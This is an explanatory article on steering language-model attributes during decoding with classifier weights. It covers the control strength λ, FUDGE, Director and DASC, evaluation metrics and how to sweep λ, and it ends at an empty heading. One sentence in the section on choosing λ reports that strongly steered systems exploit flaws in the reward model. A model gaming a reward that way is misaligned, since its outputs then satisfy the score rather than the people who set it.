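# Steering a language model's attributes during decoding: fixed and dynamic classifier weights

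## How a classifier steers a language model while it writes

Weighted decoding steers a language model toward text with a chosen property, such as a happy tone, without retraining the model. A classifier estimates how likely the text is to have the property if a given word comes next. The system raises this estimate to a power λ, called the control strength, and multiplies the result by the language model's probability for that word. A higher λ gives the classifier more influence. Choosing λ is much of the practical difficulty, because many replies lack the property if λ is too low, and if it is too high, the replies have the property but are no longer good English.

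### Writing one token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes generation as a loop: start from an initial sequence, choose the next token using the model's probabilities, append it, and repeat. The loop stops at a special end-of-text token or at a length limit.

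Decoding is the step of choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same input gives the same output. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. Many systems first limit the choice, for instance to the ten most probable tokens, to avoid drawing an absurd one. Weighted decoding works with either greedy decoding or sampling because it changes only the probabilities.

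An attribute is the property that the text should have. *ECO Decoding* (Shin, Kim and Ko, 2025) uses DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations labeled with six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) and four dialog acts. A dialog act is what an utterance does: inform, ask a question, request an action (a directive) or commit the speaker to one (a commissive). If the requested attribute is "happiness", the reply to "How was the trip?" can be any sensible answer that a reader would label happy. If it is "question", the reply should ask something, perhaps whether the other person has ever been there.

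The attribute belongs to the whole reply, while the model produces one token at a time. Bayes' rule connects the two.

### From Bayes' rule to the control strength

The plain language model supplies P(token | text so far). Steering needs something else, namely the probability of each token given that the finished text will have the attribute. Bayes' rule gives it as

P(token | text so far, attribute) = P(token | text so far) × P(attribute | text so far plus that token) ÷ P(attribute | text so far)

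The divisor is the chance, before the next token is known, that the text will end up with the attribute. It is the same for every candidate token, so it cannot affect their order. Dropping it, and rescaling the results so that they sum to 1, leaves the core formula:

P(token | text so far, attribute) ∝ P(token | text so far) × P(attribute | text so far plus that token)

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) builds its system on this factorization. The language model already provides P(token | text so far), so the only new part is a classifier for the attribute. The system needs access to the model's output probabilities but not to its internals. The classifier has to predict from a fragment whether the complete text will have the attribute. For example, "The trip was" is neither happy nor sad, and the score for adding "wonderful" estimates how often a reply that begins "The trip was wonderful" turns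 out happy. The formula would be exact if these estimates were perfect.

Weighted decoding adds an exponent:

P(token | text so far, attribute) ∝ P(token | text so far) × P(attribute | text so far plus that token)^λ

At λ = 0, the classifier's factor equals 1 for every token, so the language model's probabilities are unchanged. At λ = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. Larger values magnify the classifier's effect on token probabilities. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) uses γ instead of λ, while *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) uses ω and sets it above 1 to steer more strongly toward the attribute.

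The derivation does not directly justify values of λ above 1. Yang and Klein remark that adjusting the strength would be trivial, but they decline to do it because it departs from the Bayesian factorization. The reasons for doing it anyway are mostly practical. Classifiers are imperfect, and a user may want replies that are unmistakably happy, not just worded like typical happy replies. One way to interpret λ = 4 is that a probability raised to the fourth power is the chance that four independent continuations of the same text would all have the attribute. This is more demanding than requiring one happy continuation, and it favours tokens that make other outcomes unlikely.

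In practice, programs add logarithms instead of multiplying small numbers, so each token's score is log P(token | text so far) + λ × log P(attribute | text so far plus that token). Earlier systems used similar formulas. *Hafez* (Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues, 2017) describes a poetry generator that scored each word by its log-probability plus a weighted sum of word features, such as a sentiment value from a word list. *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints* (Baheti, Ritter and colleagues, 2018) and *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) used similar sums in chat systems. Features of single words are crude. See and colleagues found that a penalty on question words also discourages harmless statements such as "I'm learning how to knit". Learned classifiers that take in the whole text so far avoid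 this problem, and FUDGE, Director and DASC (2023) are three ways of building one.

The same control is still used on newer models. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave users of Qwen3-8B a slider for qualities such as "funny", with λ = 0 as the unsteered model and λ = 1 as the default. Their method compares each token's probability with and without the word "funny" in the prompt and, by Bayes' rule, uses the ratio in place of a trained classifier's score. The effect grew until λ reached about 3.33 and then levelled off, so they capped the slider at 3.

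### One decoding step, with invented numbers

Suppose someone asks how a trip went, the requested attribute is happiness, and the reply so far is "The trip was". This example allows only four possible next tokens to keep the arithmetic short. All the numbers below are invented.

| Candidate token | Language model's probability | Classifier's score for "happy" | Result at λ = 0 | Result at λ = 1 | Result at λ = 4 |
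|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.50 | 0.30 | **50.0%** | 29.2% | 2.2% |
| good | 0.30 | 0.60 | 30.0% | **35.0%** | 20.7% |
| wonderful | 0.15 | 0.90 | 15.0% | 26.3% | **52.5%** |
| hooray | 0.05 | 0.98 | 5.0% | 9.5% | 24.6% |

For "good" at λ = 1, the product is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. The four products sum to 0.514, so its new probability is 0.18 ÷ 0.514, or 35.0%. This sum is also the divisor omitted from Bayes' rule, the overall chance of a happy reply at this point. At λ = 4, the product for "good" is 0.30 × 0.60⁴, or about 0.039, out of a total of about 0.187.

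Under greedy decoding, the output changes abruptly as λ increases. It is "fine" for λ below about 0.74, "good" up to about 1.7, and "wonderful" up to about 12.9. Above that, the output is "The trip was hooray", which has the highest happiness score of the four but is ungrammatical. Sampling produces "hooray" at much lower values of λ, about one time in four at λ = 4.

The weight λ acts on the ratio between classifier scores. The score for "wonderful" is three times the score for "fine", so λ = 1 multiplies its odds relative to "fine" by 3, and λ = 4 multiplies them by 3⁴ = 81. If the classifier gave all four tokens the same score, every ratio would be 1 and λ would have no effect.

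### Measuring attribute and fluency

Two things need measuring: how often the output has the attribute (controllability) and how natural it is (fluency).

Researchers usually report controllability as attribute accuracy, the share of generated texts that a classifier assigns to the requested class. This classifier should be separate from the one used for steering, because text selected for a high score from one classifier will tend to score high on it even if a person would disagree. Shin and colleagues therefore trained two independent evaluators, which labelled 89.66% of test utterances correctly for emotion and 80.60% for dialog act. With these error rates, a difference of about one percentage point between two systems is weak evidence that one is more controllable, particularly for dialog acts.

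Measured accuracy also depends on the evaluator. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, re-tested twelve systems under shared conditions, with three classifiers for sentiment and three for topic. On the same texts, GeDi's sentiment accuracy was 91.2% when averaged over the three classifiers and 97.4% by their majority vote. Most results were also lower than those in the original papers. Accuracy figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and it is safer to compare methods that one team ran with one evaluator.

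Perplexity, a common measure of fluency, captures how predictable a text is to a language model, often not the one that generated it. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If every token in a text had probability 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Lower values normally count as more fluent, but a predictable text is not necessarily a good one. When Yang and Klein had systems complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets, the plain GPT-2 model's lines had a mean perplexity of 44.3 and Shakespeare's own had 333.8, because the scoring model was fitted to modern English.

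The grammar score is the average probability that the outputs are grammatical, as estimated by a classifier. The classifier is trained on CoLA, which Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) introduced in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*. CoLA contains 10,657 sentences from the linguistics literature, each labeled acceptable or unacceptable. For example, "They can sing" is acceptable, and "many evidence was provided" is not. Because the labels concern sentences in isolation, a well-formed reply can get a high grammar score even if it is irrelevant to the question.

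Dist-n measures the variety of generated text. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) defines it as the number of distinct n-word sequences divided by the total number of generated words. The text "so good so good" has two distinct words out of four, so its Dist-1 is 0.5. A system asked to express happiness could achieve high accuracy by answering everything with "That's great!", but its Dist-n would be low.

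ROUGE measures word overlap with a human-written reference reply. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. ROUGE is probably the weakest of these measures for conversation, where many different replies can be equally good. See and colleagues cite earlier work that found little or no correlation between word-overlap measures and human judgments of dialogue. Some studies therefore add human ratings, usually on small samples.

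Raising λ tends to increase accuracy but reduce fluency, so one pair of accuracy and fluency scores per method is not enough to show which of two methods is better. It is fairer to run each method at many values of λ and plot fluency against accuracy as a trade-off curve. The better method has higher accuracy at the same fluency.

### Entropy, and whether one λ is enough

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. The formula is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the options, and the result is in bits. With four possible next tokens:

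- After "Thank you very", probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.24 bits.
- After "My favourite food is", probabilities of 0.25 each give an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four options.

The same λ has very different effects at these two points. Suppose the classifier scores some rival token three times as high as the language model's top choice. After "My favourite food is", where all four tokens start out equally likely, any λ above zero puts the rival ahead. After "Thank you very", the rival starts out 97 times less likely than the top choice and overtakes it only when λ exceeds about 4.2, and the phrase would then probably no longer make sense.

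In the chat experiments of See and colleagues, the weight at which a whole reply turned into nonsense also varied from example to example. Yet the usual practice is to apply one λ to every token of every reply. A single value may not suit every context, in which case the strength would have to change with the text, perhaps at every token.

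## Building the attribute classifier: FUDGE, Director and DASC

The classifier in weighted decoding has to score unfinished text for many candidate tokens at every step. An ordinary text classifier is poorly suited to this because it was trained on complete texts. The number of fragments is also large, since a 20-token reply involves a million of them when the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens.

FUDGE (2021), Director (2022) and DASC (2023) solve this problem in different ways. Their developers tested them on language models with roughly 100 million to 3 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. The comparisons between designs are more likely to hold for newer models than the accuracy figures are.

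### FUDGE: a separate classifier trained on every prefix

Yang and Klein turn each labelled text into many training examples. The happy reply "The trip was wonderful" becomes four examples labelled "happy": "The", "The trip", "The trip was" and the full sentence. The sad reply "The trip was awful" yields the same first three fragments, labelled "sad". Given these conflicting labels, the best a classifier can do is output the share of replies starting with each fragment that are happy. For these two replies, that share is 0.5 after "The trip was" and 1 after "The trip was wonderful". This is the probability needed for Bayes' rule.

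Because the label describes the finished text, the classifier can favour tokens that don't show the attribute themselves but make it more likely later. On the topic "space", FUDGE wrote about a "mysterious ship" because the phrase leads easily to "Earth", which was on its list of space words, although "ship" was not. In another example, a line of verse had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, "clear" would have rhymed but come too early, so FUDGE wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable.

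The classifier's estimates depend on its training texts, which ideally would be texts that the language model itself might write. For their poetry and topic tests, Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts from GPT2-Medium, the model they were going to steer. For formality, they used a collection of human-written sentences.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, study a related setting, where a model scores replies by how well people like them. They prove that prefix training can give an opening a low score even when the best possible reply starts that way, if most training texts with that opening happen to turn out badly. They propose scoring an opening by its best completion instead of its average one. For weighted decoding with sampling, the average seems the better target, since the language model may well write one of the bad completions.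 But an average estimated from two or three training texts is still unreliable.

FUDGE's classifier is usually an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text one token at a time and uses less compute than newer kinds. The classifier has to divide text into the same tokens as the language model, but FUDGE otherwise needs only that model's output probabilities. A user can therefore switch to a larger language model that uses the same tokens and keep the classifier.

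### What FUDGE achieved

The most demanding test used couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. Given the first line, GPT2-Medium (345 million parameters) had to write a second line that was in iambic meter, had exactly ten syllables, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. A rule-based program checked these conditions on 154 couplets.

| System | Success | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Medium, unsteered | 0 | 0.52 |
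| GPT2-Medium, fine-tuned for the task | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 |

PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models, 2019) also steers with a classifier, using its gradients to alter the language model's internal activations at each step. Yang and Klein suspect that PPLM failed here because the activations hold little usable information about meter and rhyme. FUDGE's classifiers work on the text itself. FUDGE's output was somewhat less grammatical than the unsteered model's, but the loss was no greater than with fine-tuning. Shakespeare's lines passed the check only 45% of the time, mostly because the program rejects loose rhymes and archaic pronunciations. The success rates are therefore a poor measure of the verse's quality.

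The second test covered seven topics, including space, politics and religion. The success score was the average number of distinct topic-related words in a text, excluding words on the topic list given to the system. FUDGE scored 0.59, PPLM 0.48, a fine-tuned model 0.28 and the unsteered model 0.22. A simpler form of weighted decoding, which added a fixed bonus to every word on the topic list, scored 0.14 and often just repeated the list. In paired comparisons, human raters judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, against 45% of PPLM's, and rated FUDGE slightly more fluent (4.16 against 4.05 out of 5). Generating all 420 texts took FUDGE 15 minutes and PPLM a few hours.

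The gain in formality was smaller. Yang and Klein steered a model that translated informal spoken Spanish into English. The average formality score rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference translations, changed little, from 22.03 to 22.18. A second model that rewrote the finished translations in a formal style reached 0.97 for formality, but BLEU fell to 9.63 because the rewrites lost much of the meaning. FUDGE's effect may have been small partly because it leaves its scores unscaled, which corresponds to λ = 1.

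### The cost of scoring candidates one at a time

FUDGE has to run its classifier separately for each candidate token. To limit the work, Yang and Klein score only the 200 tokens that the language model considers most probable. This reduces control only slightly. On the topic test, success was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400. However, a token outside the top 200 can never appear, no matter how well it suits the attribute.

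Two hundred runs per step are practical with a small LSTM but slow with a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), by Deng and Raffel, reduces the computation by using a transformer that reads only from left to right. The transformer's internal results for earlier tokens don't change when a new token is added, so the program can store them and process only the new token for each candidate. For 200 candidates and a 20-token reply, this takes about 4,000 token computations instead of 42,000.

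The amount of computation still grows in proportion to the number of candidates. Scoring all possible next tokens in a single pass over the text so far saves more time. Rashid and colleagues built a scorer that does this for reward-guided generation, and the average time per text on a summarization dataset fell from 19.4 to 2.99 seconds.

GeDi and DExperts also score the whole vocabulary at once. They run separate language models trained on text with and without the attribute and compare their probabilities for each token. This takes more computation than an extra output layer. Krause and colleagues measured 0.095 seconds per token for GeDi and 0.060 for GPT2-XL alone, and *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports two to three times the plain model's decoding time. Controlling several attributes can also require loading several such models.

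### Director: a second output layer on the language model

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Its output layer, or head, has a separate row of weights for each token in the vocabulary and combines each row with the hidden state to give that token a score. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

Director adds a second head of the same shape. Its output for "wonderful" estimates how likely the text is to have the attribute if "wonderful" comes next. The program doesn't have to feed "wonderful" into the network to get this estimate, because the token has its own row of weights in the second head. One pass therefore produces both the next-token probabilities and the classifier's scores for the whole vocabulary.

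The second head applies a sigmoid function to each token's score separately, which gives a probability between 0 and 1. Softmax would force the probabilities to sum to 1, so it couldn't assign 0.9 to each of "good", "great" and "wonderful", even if each led to a happy reply nine times out of ten.

Arora and colleagues train the two heads together with the loss

L = L_LM + γ × L_class

L_LM is the usual language-model loss, the negative log-probability of the token that came next. L_class is the negative log-probability that the second head gives to the correct attribute label, computed at each token of a labelled text. Training alternates between batches of ordinary text and batches of labelled text, and both update the shared part of the network. Labelled texts can include bad examples, such as toxic messages, which a standard language model would only learn to imitate.

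The training weight γ and the control strength λ are different settings, although Arora and colleagues write both as γ. Their best model for avoiding contradictions used a training weight of 0.5 and a control strength of 1.

### Most of Director's outputs have no label

Scoring every token at once leaves most of the classifier's outputs without labels in training. Suppose a reply labelled happy begins "The trip was wonderful". After "The trip was", this example provides a label for "wonderful" but not for "awful", "long" or any other token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 49,999 outputs get no label at that point. These outputs can take arbitrary values, which decoding will still use.

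Arora and colleagues add a penalty that pulls all the unlabelled outputs toward 0.5. This treats them as neutral, so a token with evidence for the attribute scores higher than they do. The penalty improved results on both tasks below.

### What Director achieved

In the safety task, BlenderBot, a 400-million-parameter chatbot, had to reply to toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions. Without steering, its replies were often toxic too. In the contradiction task, it had to avoid contradicting anything said earlier in the conversation. A separately trained classifier judged the replies.

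| System | Safety accuracy | Safety: seconds per example | Contradiction accuracy | Contradiction: seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered chatbot | 0.607 | 0.228 | 0.770 | 0.195 |
| Reranking of finished replies | 0.746 | 0.247 | 0.870 | 0.203 |
| FUDGE | 0.628 | 1.988 | 0.880 | 7.347 |
| Director | 0.903 | 0.316 | 0.921 | 0.190 |
| Director with the pull toward 0.5 | 0.933 | 0.286 | 0.942 | 0.238 |
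| Director with the language model frozen | 0.775 | 0.523 | 0.914 | 0.238 |

Director improved safety without noticeably harming ordinary conversation. Its word overlap with human replies on a standard chat dataset was 0.156, compared with 0.159 for the unsteered chatbot. Safety scores followed a similar pattern with a 3-billion-parameter version, where Director reached 0.862, FUDGE 0.598 and the unsteered model 0.561.

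Human raters also found Director safer than the unsteered chatbot, but they were less generous. They judged 107 of 150 Director replies safe (71%), compared with 54 for the chatbot. They preferred Director's reply 67 times and the chatbot's 17 times, with 66 ties. Many of Director's replies were apologetic, such as "I'm sorry. I didn't mean to hurt your feelings." Arora and colleagues note that some were generic or only loosely connected to the message.

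The comparison probably understates FUDGE's safety performance. Arora and colleagues let it choose among only the top 10 tokens, not 200, and after a toxic message few of those may be good options. On contradictions, FUDGE and Director were only about four percentage points apart. Director's speed advantage is more convincing, since FUDGE was 6 to 39 times slower even with so few candidates. Small timing differences mean little, because the frozen version of Director was slower than the normal one despite having the same architecture.

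Freezing means leaving the language model unchanged and training only the new head. This guarantees that the text is unchanged at λ = 0, but it lowered safety accuracy from 0.903 to 0.775. A hidden state trained only to predict the next token apparently contains too little information about toxicity for a single layer to extract. For contradictions, freezing made almost no difference. Joint training slightly worsened the language model's perplexity in some experiments. The choice between freezing and joint training matters for later comparisons because Shin and colleagues froze the language model for all three methods when they tested dynamic strength.

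### What a single pass cannot represent

Director's head also has a mathematical limit. Before the sigmoid, each score is the dot product of the hidden state and the token's weights, which multiplies them number by number and adds the results. If the hidden state has d numbers, a table of these scores with one row for each possible text and one column for each token has rank at most d. This means that every row is a combination of the same d or fewer basic patterns.

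*On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) gives an example where this matters. A system must allow certain pairs of first and last names and block others, so each first name requires its own pattern of scores over last names. With more than d such first names, a single head may be unable to score all the pairs correctly. A FUDGE-style classifier does not have this limit because it processes each candidate through the full network.

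Typical attributes do not seem to need this flexibility. Troshin and colleagues found that the scores of a candidate-by-candidate classifier for toxicity and sentiment had a rank below d. They then trained a single-pass model to imitate it, and this model matched the original's trade-off curve for toxicity and did slightly better for sentiment. The single-pass design is therefore a reasonable default for tone or safety, while rules about specific combinations of words may justify the slower candidate-by-candidate design.

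### DASC: similar tokens share evidence

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *Semantic Space Grounded Weighted Decoding for Multi-Attribute Controllable Dialogue Generation*, point out a weakness in Director's pull toward 0.5. In the happy reply "nice to meet you", the first word, "nice", gets the label 1. "Glad" would also have been a good start and "sad" would not, but Director pulls both toward 0.5 because neither occurred. It can still learn the difference from other replies that contain these words, but it has a separate row of weights for each token, which it must learn from that token's own examples, and rare tokens have very few.

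DASC (Dialogue Attribute Space Controller) places tokens and contexts in a shared space with p dimensions. Each token has a position in this space, called its attribute token embedding. For each attribute, a small layer converts the language model's hidden state into another position, the attribute context embedding. The classifier's score comes from the dot product of the two:

P(attribute | text so far plus that token) = sigmoid(context embedding · token embedding)

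The probability is high when the two embeddings point in similar directions. Here is an invented example with two dimensions, in which the context embedding for "happy" is (2, 0.5):

| Token | Token embedding | Dot product | Probability of "happy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice | (1.0, 0.4) | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| glad | (0.9, 0.5) | 2.05 | 0.89 |
| sad | (−1.0, 0.6) | −1.70 | 0.15 |

When DASC trains on "nice to meet you", it moves the context embedding slightly toward the embedding of "nice". This also raises the score for "glad", whose embedding points the same way, and lowers the score for "sad", whose embedding points roughly the opposite way. DASC so learns something about words that did not occur in the example, without needing artificial labels of 0.5.

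The positions are learned in training, so the method works only if words with similar effects on the attribute end up close together. Zhang and colleagues plotted a selection of embeddings and found that such words were close together. Words such as "love" and "miserable" were clearly apart in the attribute space, and "handsome" was close to "male" even though the two are different kinds of word.

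DASC adds a term to Director's token-level classification loss. This term trains a small extra layer to predict the attribute from the context embedding alone, before the next token is known, which helps move the context embeddings for each attribute into the right region.

### Controlling several attributes at once

A user may want a reply that is both happy and a question. Applying Bayes' rule then requires the probability that the finished text will have both attributes. Training a separate classifier for each combination would require enough examples of each, and these quickly become scarce as attributes are added. Three gender styles, eight emotions and a choice between question and statement already make 48 combinations.

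All three methods avoid this by scoring each attribute separately and multiplying the results:

P(token | text so far, happy, question) ∝ P(token | text so far) × P(happy | text so far plus that token)^λ × P(question | text so far plus that token)^λ

The multiplication assumes conditional independence, meaning that, for a given text so far and next token, knowing that the reply will be happy does not change the chance that it will be a question. This assumption can fail badly. Suppose that token A leads to happy questions half the time and sad statements the other half, while token B leads to happy statements half the time and sad questions the other half. Both tokens have a 50% chance of a happy reply and a 50% chance of a question, so the product is 25% for each. But the actual chance of a happy question is 50% after A and zero after B.

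An error that is the same for every candidate does no harm, because rescaling removes it. The independence assumption is also more plausible for some attributes than for others. Yang and Klein used separate classifiers for meter, rhyme and sentence endings in their couplets, and these attributes are probably close to independent. They were less sure about their topic test, where each word on the topic list counted as a separate attribute.

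A second difficulty is that the classifiers may differ in how extreme their scores are. If the happiness scores range from 0.1 to 0.9 and the question scores only from 0.45 to 0.55, the happiness classifier can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of 9, but the question classifier by a factor of only about 1.2. The same λ then gives happiness far more influence. Shin and colleagues give such differences in scale and calibration as one reason accuracy often falls when a system controls several attributes.

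Arora and colleagues built Director for one attribute. Zhang and colleagues extended it by adding a head for each attribute and summing the heads' logits, which are the scores before the sigmoid. A logit is the logarithm of the odds p ÷ (1 − p), so summing logits multiplies odds, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a way of multiplying probabilities. The difference is largest when p is near 1. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies the probability by 1.1 but the odds by 11. With logits, the decoder therefore continues to favor the highest-scoring tokens strongly even when the alternatives are already very likely to have the attribute.

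DASC averages the context embeddings of the requested attributes and takes the dot product of the result with each token embedding. This equals the average of the attributes' separate dot products, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as blending the attributes' meanings in the embedding space. In practice, they also multiply the control strength by the number of attributes, which turns the average back into a sum. DASC therefore combines attributes by the same rule as the extended Director, so any difference in results has to come from the shared token embeddings.

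The embeddings do make DASC much smaller. For K attributes, a vocabulary of |V| tokens and a hidden state of d numbers, the extra parameters are approximately:

- Director: d × |V| × K
- DASC: d × p × K + |V| × p

The main experiment of Zhang and colleagues used 13 attributes, and the reported totals imply a hidden state of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of about 21,100 tokens. At these sizes, Director needs 768 × 21,100 × 13, or about 211 million extra parameters, nearly twice the 116 million of the language model itself. DASC needs 16 million with p = 512 and 128 million with p = 4,096. DASC saves parameters mostly when there are many attributes. For a single attribute, Director would need about 16 million and DASC with p = 4,096 about 90 million.

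### What DASC achieved

The main experiment used DuLemon, a collection of Chinese conversations with about 353,000 training utterances. The requested attributes were a gender style (male, female or neutral), one of eight emotions and whether the reply should be a question. DuLemon has no labels for these, so Zhang and colleagues added them using two classifiers and a rule based on question marks.

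CTRL, the strongest alternative to weighted decoding in the comparison, fine-tunes the language model on dialogues labelled with attribute codes. The table gives accuracy according to the automatic classifiers, followed by human ratings from 1 to 4.

| System | Gender style | Emotion | Question | Interesting (human) | Sensible (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 68.5% | 46.3% | 69.6% | 2.04 | 3.46 |
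| CTRL | 85.3% | 77.5% | 100% | 2.24 | 3.46 |
| Director | 95.8% | 86.7% | 100% | 2.25 | 3.26 |
| DASC | 95.9% | 86.1% | 100% | 2.37 | 3.28 |

The classifiers that labelled the training data also scored the output, which favours systems trained on those labels, so human ratings are an important check. Two volunteers rated replies to 100 conversations and found the requested emotion in 88% of DASC's replies, 87% of Director's and 82% of CTRL's. CTRL also came last of the three in the automatic evaluation, but by a larger margin. The volunteers noticed that the systems sometimes expressed gender through stereotypes, such as a soldier for the male style, a problem that automatic accuracy does not show.

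DASC and Director controlled attributes about equally well. Replies from both were less sensible than those from CTRL or the unsteered model, so weighted decoding raised accuracy but lowered quality somewhat. DASC needed far fewer parameters than Director. With p = 512, its average accuracy was 92.6%, against 94.1% for Director with 13 times as many extra parameters, and its replies were slightly closer in meaning to the human ones. DASC also performed better when the requested emotion did not suit the conversation.

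A smaller test used English conversations in which one person gives emotional support to another. The attributes were support strategies, such as restating the problem or reflecting the other person's feelings. Human judges found the requested strategy in 70% of DASC's replies, 52% of CTRL's and 27% of the unsteered model's. The test did not include Director, so it shows only that DASC can handle attributes less obvious than emotion.

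### Which classifier to use

| | FUDGE | Director | DASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Complete texts with labels | Labelled texts and ordinary text | Texts with labels for each attribute |
| Access to the language model | Output probabilities | Hidden states, and preferably the weights | Hidden states, and preferably the weights |
| Classifier work per step | One run per candidate | One extra output layer per attribute | One small layer per attribute and one shared comparison with all tokens |
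| Adding an attribute | Another classifier | Another full output layer | Another small layer |

Shin and colleagues provide a rare comparison of all three methods on the same model, a frozen 176-million-parameter chatbot called DialoGPT. They tuned each method's fixed strength until its grammar score matched that of the unsteered model. Emotion accuracy was similar, at 79.9% for Director, 77.0% for FUDGE and 74.7% for DASC. For dialog acts, accuracy was 71.0% for Director, but only 42.6% for DASC and 41.1% for FUDGE. Director and DASC nearly tied on DuLemon, however, so the best choice seems to depend on the dataset and the attribute.

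FUDGE is the natural option when the language model runs on someone else's server and provides only its token probabilities. It also suits attributes that a program can check, because the language model can generate unlimited training texts for the program to label. It becomes slow if the attribute requires a large classifier.

Director is the better starting point when the weights are accessible and there are only one or two attributes to control. It adds little decoding time and did best in Shin and colleagues' comparison. If the attribute is subtle, training the whole network is worthwhile, as long as a slight change to the underlying language model is acceptable. DASC becomes attractive as the number of attributes grows, especially when memory is limited or each attribute has few examples.

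## Choosing a fixed control strength

No formula gives the best λ, so developers find it by trying several values. It depends on the language model, the classifier, the attribute and how much loss of quality the user will accept. Bayes' rule corresponds to λ = 1, but practitioners often use much higher values.

### The sweep

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Generate replies at λ = 0 for a set of held-out contexts, meaning contexts that the classifier did not see in training. Their fluency and attribute accuracy are the baseline.
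2. Generate replies to the same contexts at increasing values of λ. Doubling it each time (0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) covers a wide range cheaply, and finer steps can follow where the results change quickly.
3. Plot fluency against attribute accuracy to get the trade-off curve.
4. Decide on the lowest acceptable fluency, and take the λ with the highest accuracy that still meets it.
5. Read some outputs at both ends of the range and at the chosen value. The low end reveals whether steering has any effect, and the high end reveals what failure looks like and whether the fluency measure detects it.

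The final scores should come from a fresh set of contexts, because the chosen λ will suit the first set slightly too well.

Arora and colleagues tuned Director on validation data in much this way and chose λ = 5 for safety, 1 for avoiding contradictions and 0.8 for avoiding repetition. In the safety sweep, reply quality fell steadily as λ rose, so they had to judge how much loss was acceptable. They measured safety on replies to toxic comments but quality on ordinary conversations. This makes sense for safety, because the control is always on and most messages are harmless. If the user requests an attribute for a particular reply, the attribute and quality should be measured on the same contexts.

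The limit in step 4 can be as strict as no loss of fluency compared with λ = 0. Another option is to limit how far the system drifts from the unsteered model, as Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) did in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. They varied the strength and plotted the average reward, a score for qualities such as helpfulness, against the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the average, over texts the steered system generates, of the natural logarithm of how much more probable each text is under that system than under the original model. They considered only values below 10, because systems beyond that show clear signs of exploiting flaws in the reward. A divergence of 10 is already large, since it means the steered system's texts are typically about 22,000 times more probable under it than under the original model. KL divergence is comparable across methods and needs no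 fluency classifier, but it also counts harmless changes in wording as drift.

Values of λ are not comparable across methods because λ multiplies scores on different scales. Krause and colleagues, for example, divide the log-probabilities behind GeDi's classifier by the length of the text so far. At the twentieth token, the difference between two candidates therefore counts one twentieth as much as it would without the division. A strength that works for GeDi is a poor guide to the right one for FUDGE or Director, and λ has to be swept again for each new classifier.

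### What the outputs look like: See and colleagues

See and colleagues published sample replies at each strength. Their chatbot used hand-made word features instead of a learned classifier, with a weight that plays the role of λ. For specificity, the feature was how rare a word is. These are replies to someone who says they are studying law:

| Weight | Average word rareness | Reply |
|---|---|---|
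| −5 | 0.6% | "Oh" |
| 0 | 17.1% | "That sounds like a lot of fun!" |
| 3 | 18.3% | The same remark, followed by "How long have you been studying?" |
| 7 | 38.5% | "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test" |
| 10 | 71.9% | "Oh wow! Merna jean isa paino yi hao hui…" |

A weight of 3 barely changes the rareness score but adds a sensible follow-up question. At 7 the sentence is garbled, and at 10 it is gibberish.

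For relatedness, the feature was how similar a word's meaning is to the other person's last message, which here asked whether the chatbot often goes out for coffee:

| Weight | Similarity to the message | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.05 | "I am a musician." |
| 0 | −0.02 | "I do, when I am not playing the piano." |
| 5 | 0.40 | "I do, usually at starbucks." |
| 8 | 0.59 | "Not usually, especially when you drink latte." |
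| 11 | 0.72 | "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc." |

The reply at a weight of 5 is the best, but the list of drinks at 11 has the highest similarity score. Someone who looked only at that score would keep raising the weight.

The third attribute was asking questions. The feature rewarded question marks and words such as "what" and "who", and a positive weight could produce "What???????" or "Who? When? How?". This happens partly because the feature gives every question mark the same bonus, however many came before. A classifier that predicts whether the whole reply will be a question should be less prone to this failure. After "What?", the reply is already a question whatever comes next, so all candidates score about the same and λ has little effect.

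For specificity, the weight that produced nonsense differed from example to example, so a sweep can only find the weight that works best on average. At that weight, some replies may already be nonsense, while others could have stayed fluent at a higher one. Averages can also hide how suddenly a single reply may lose fluency (attribute collapse).

### Which settings people preferred

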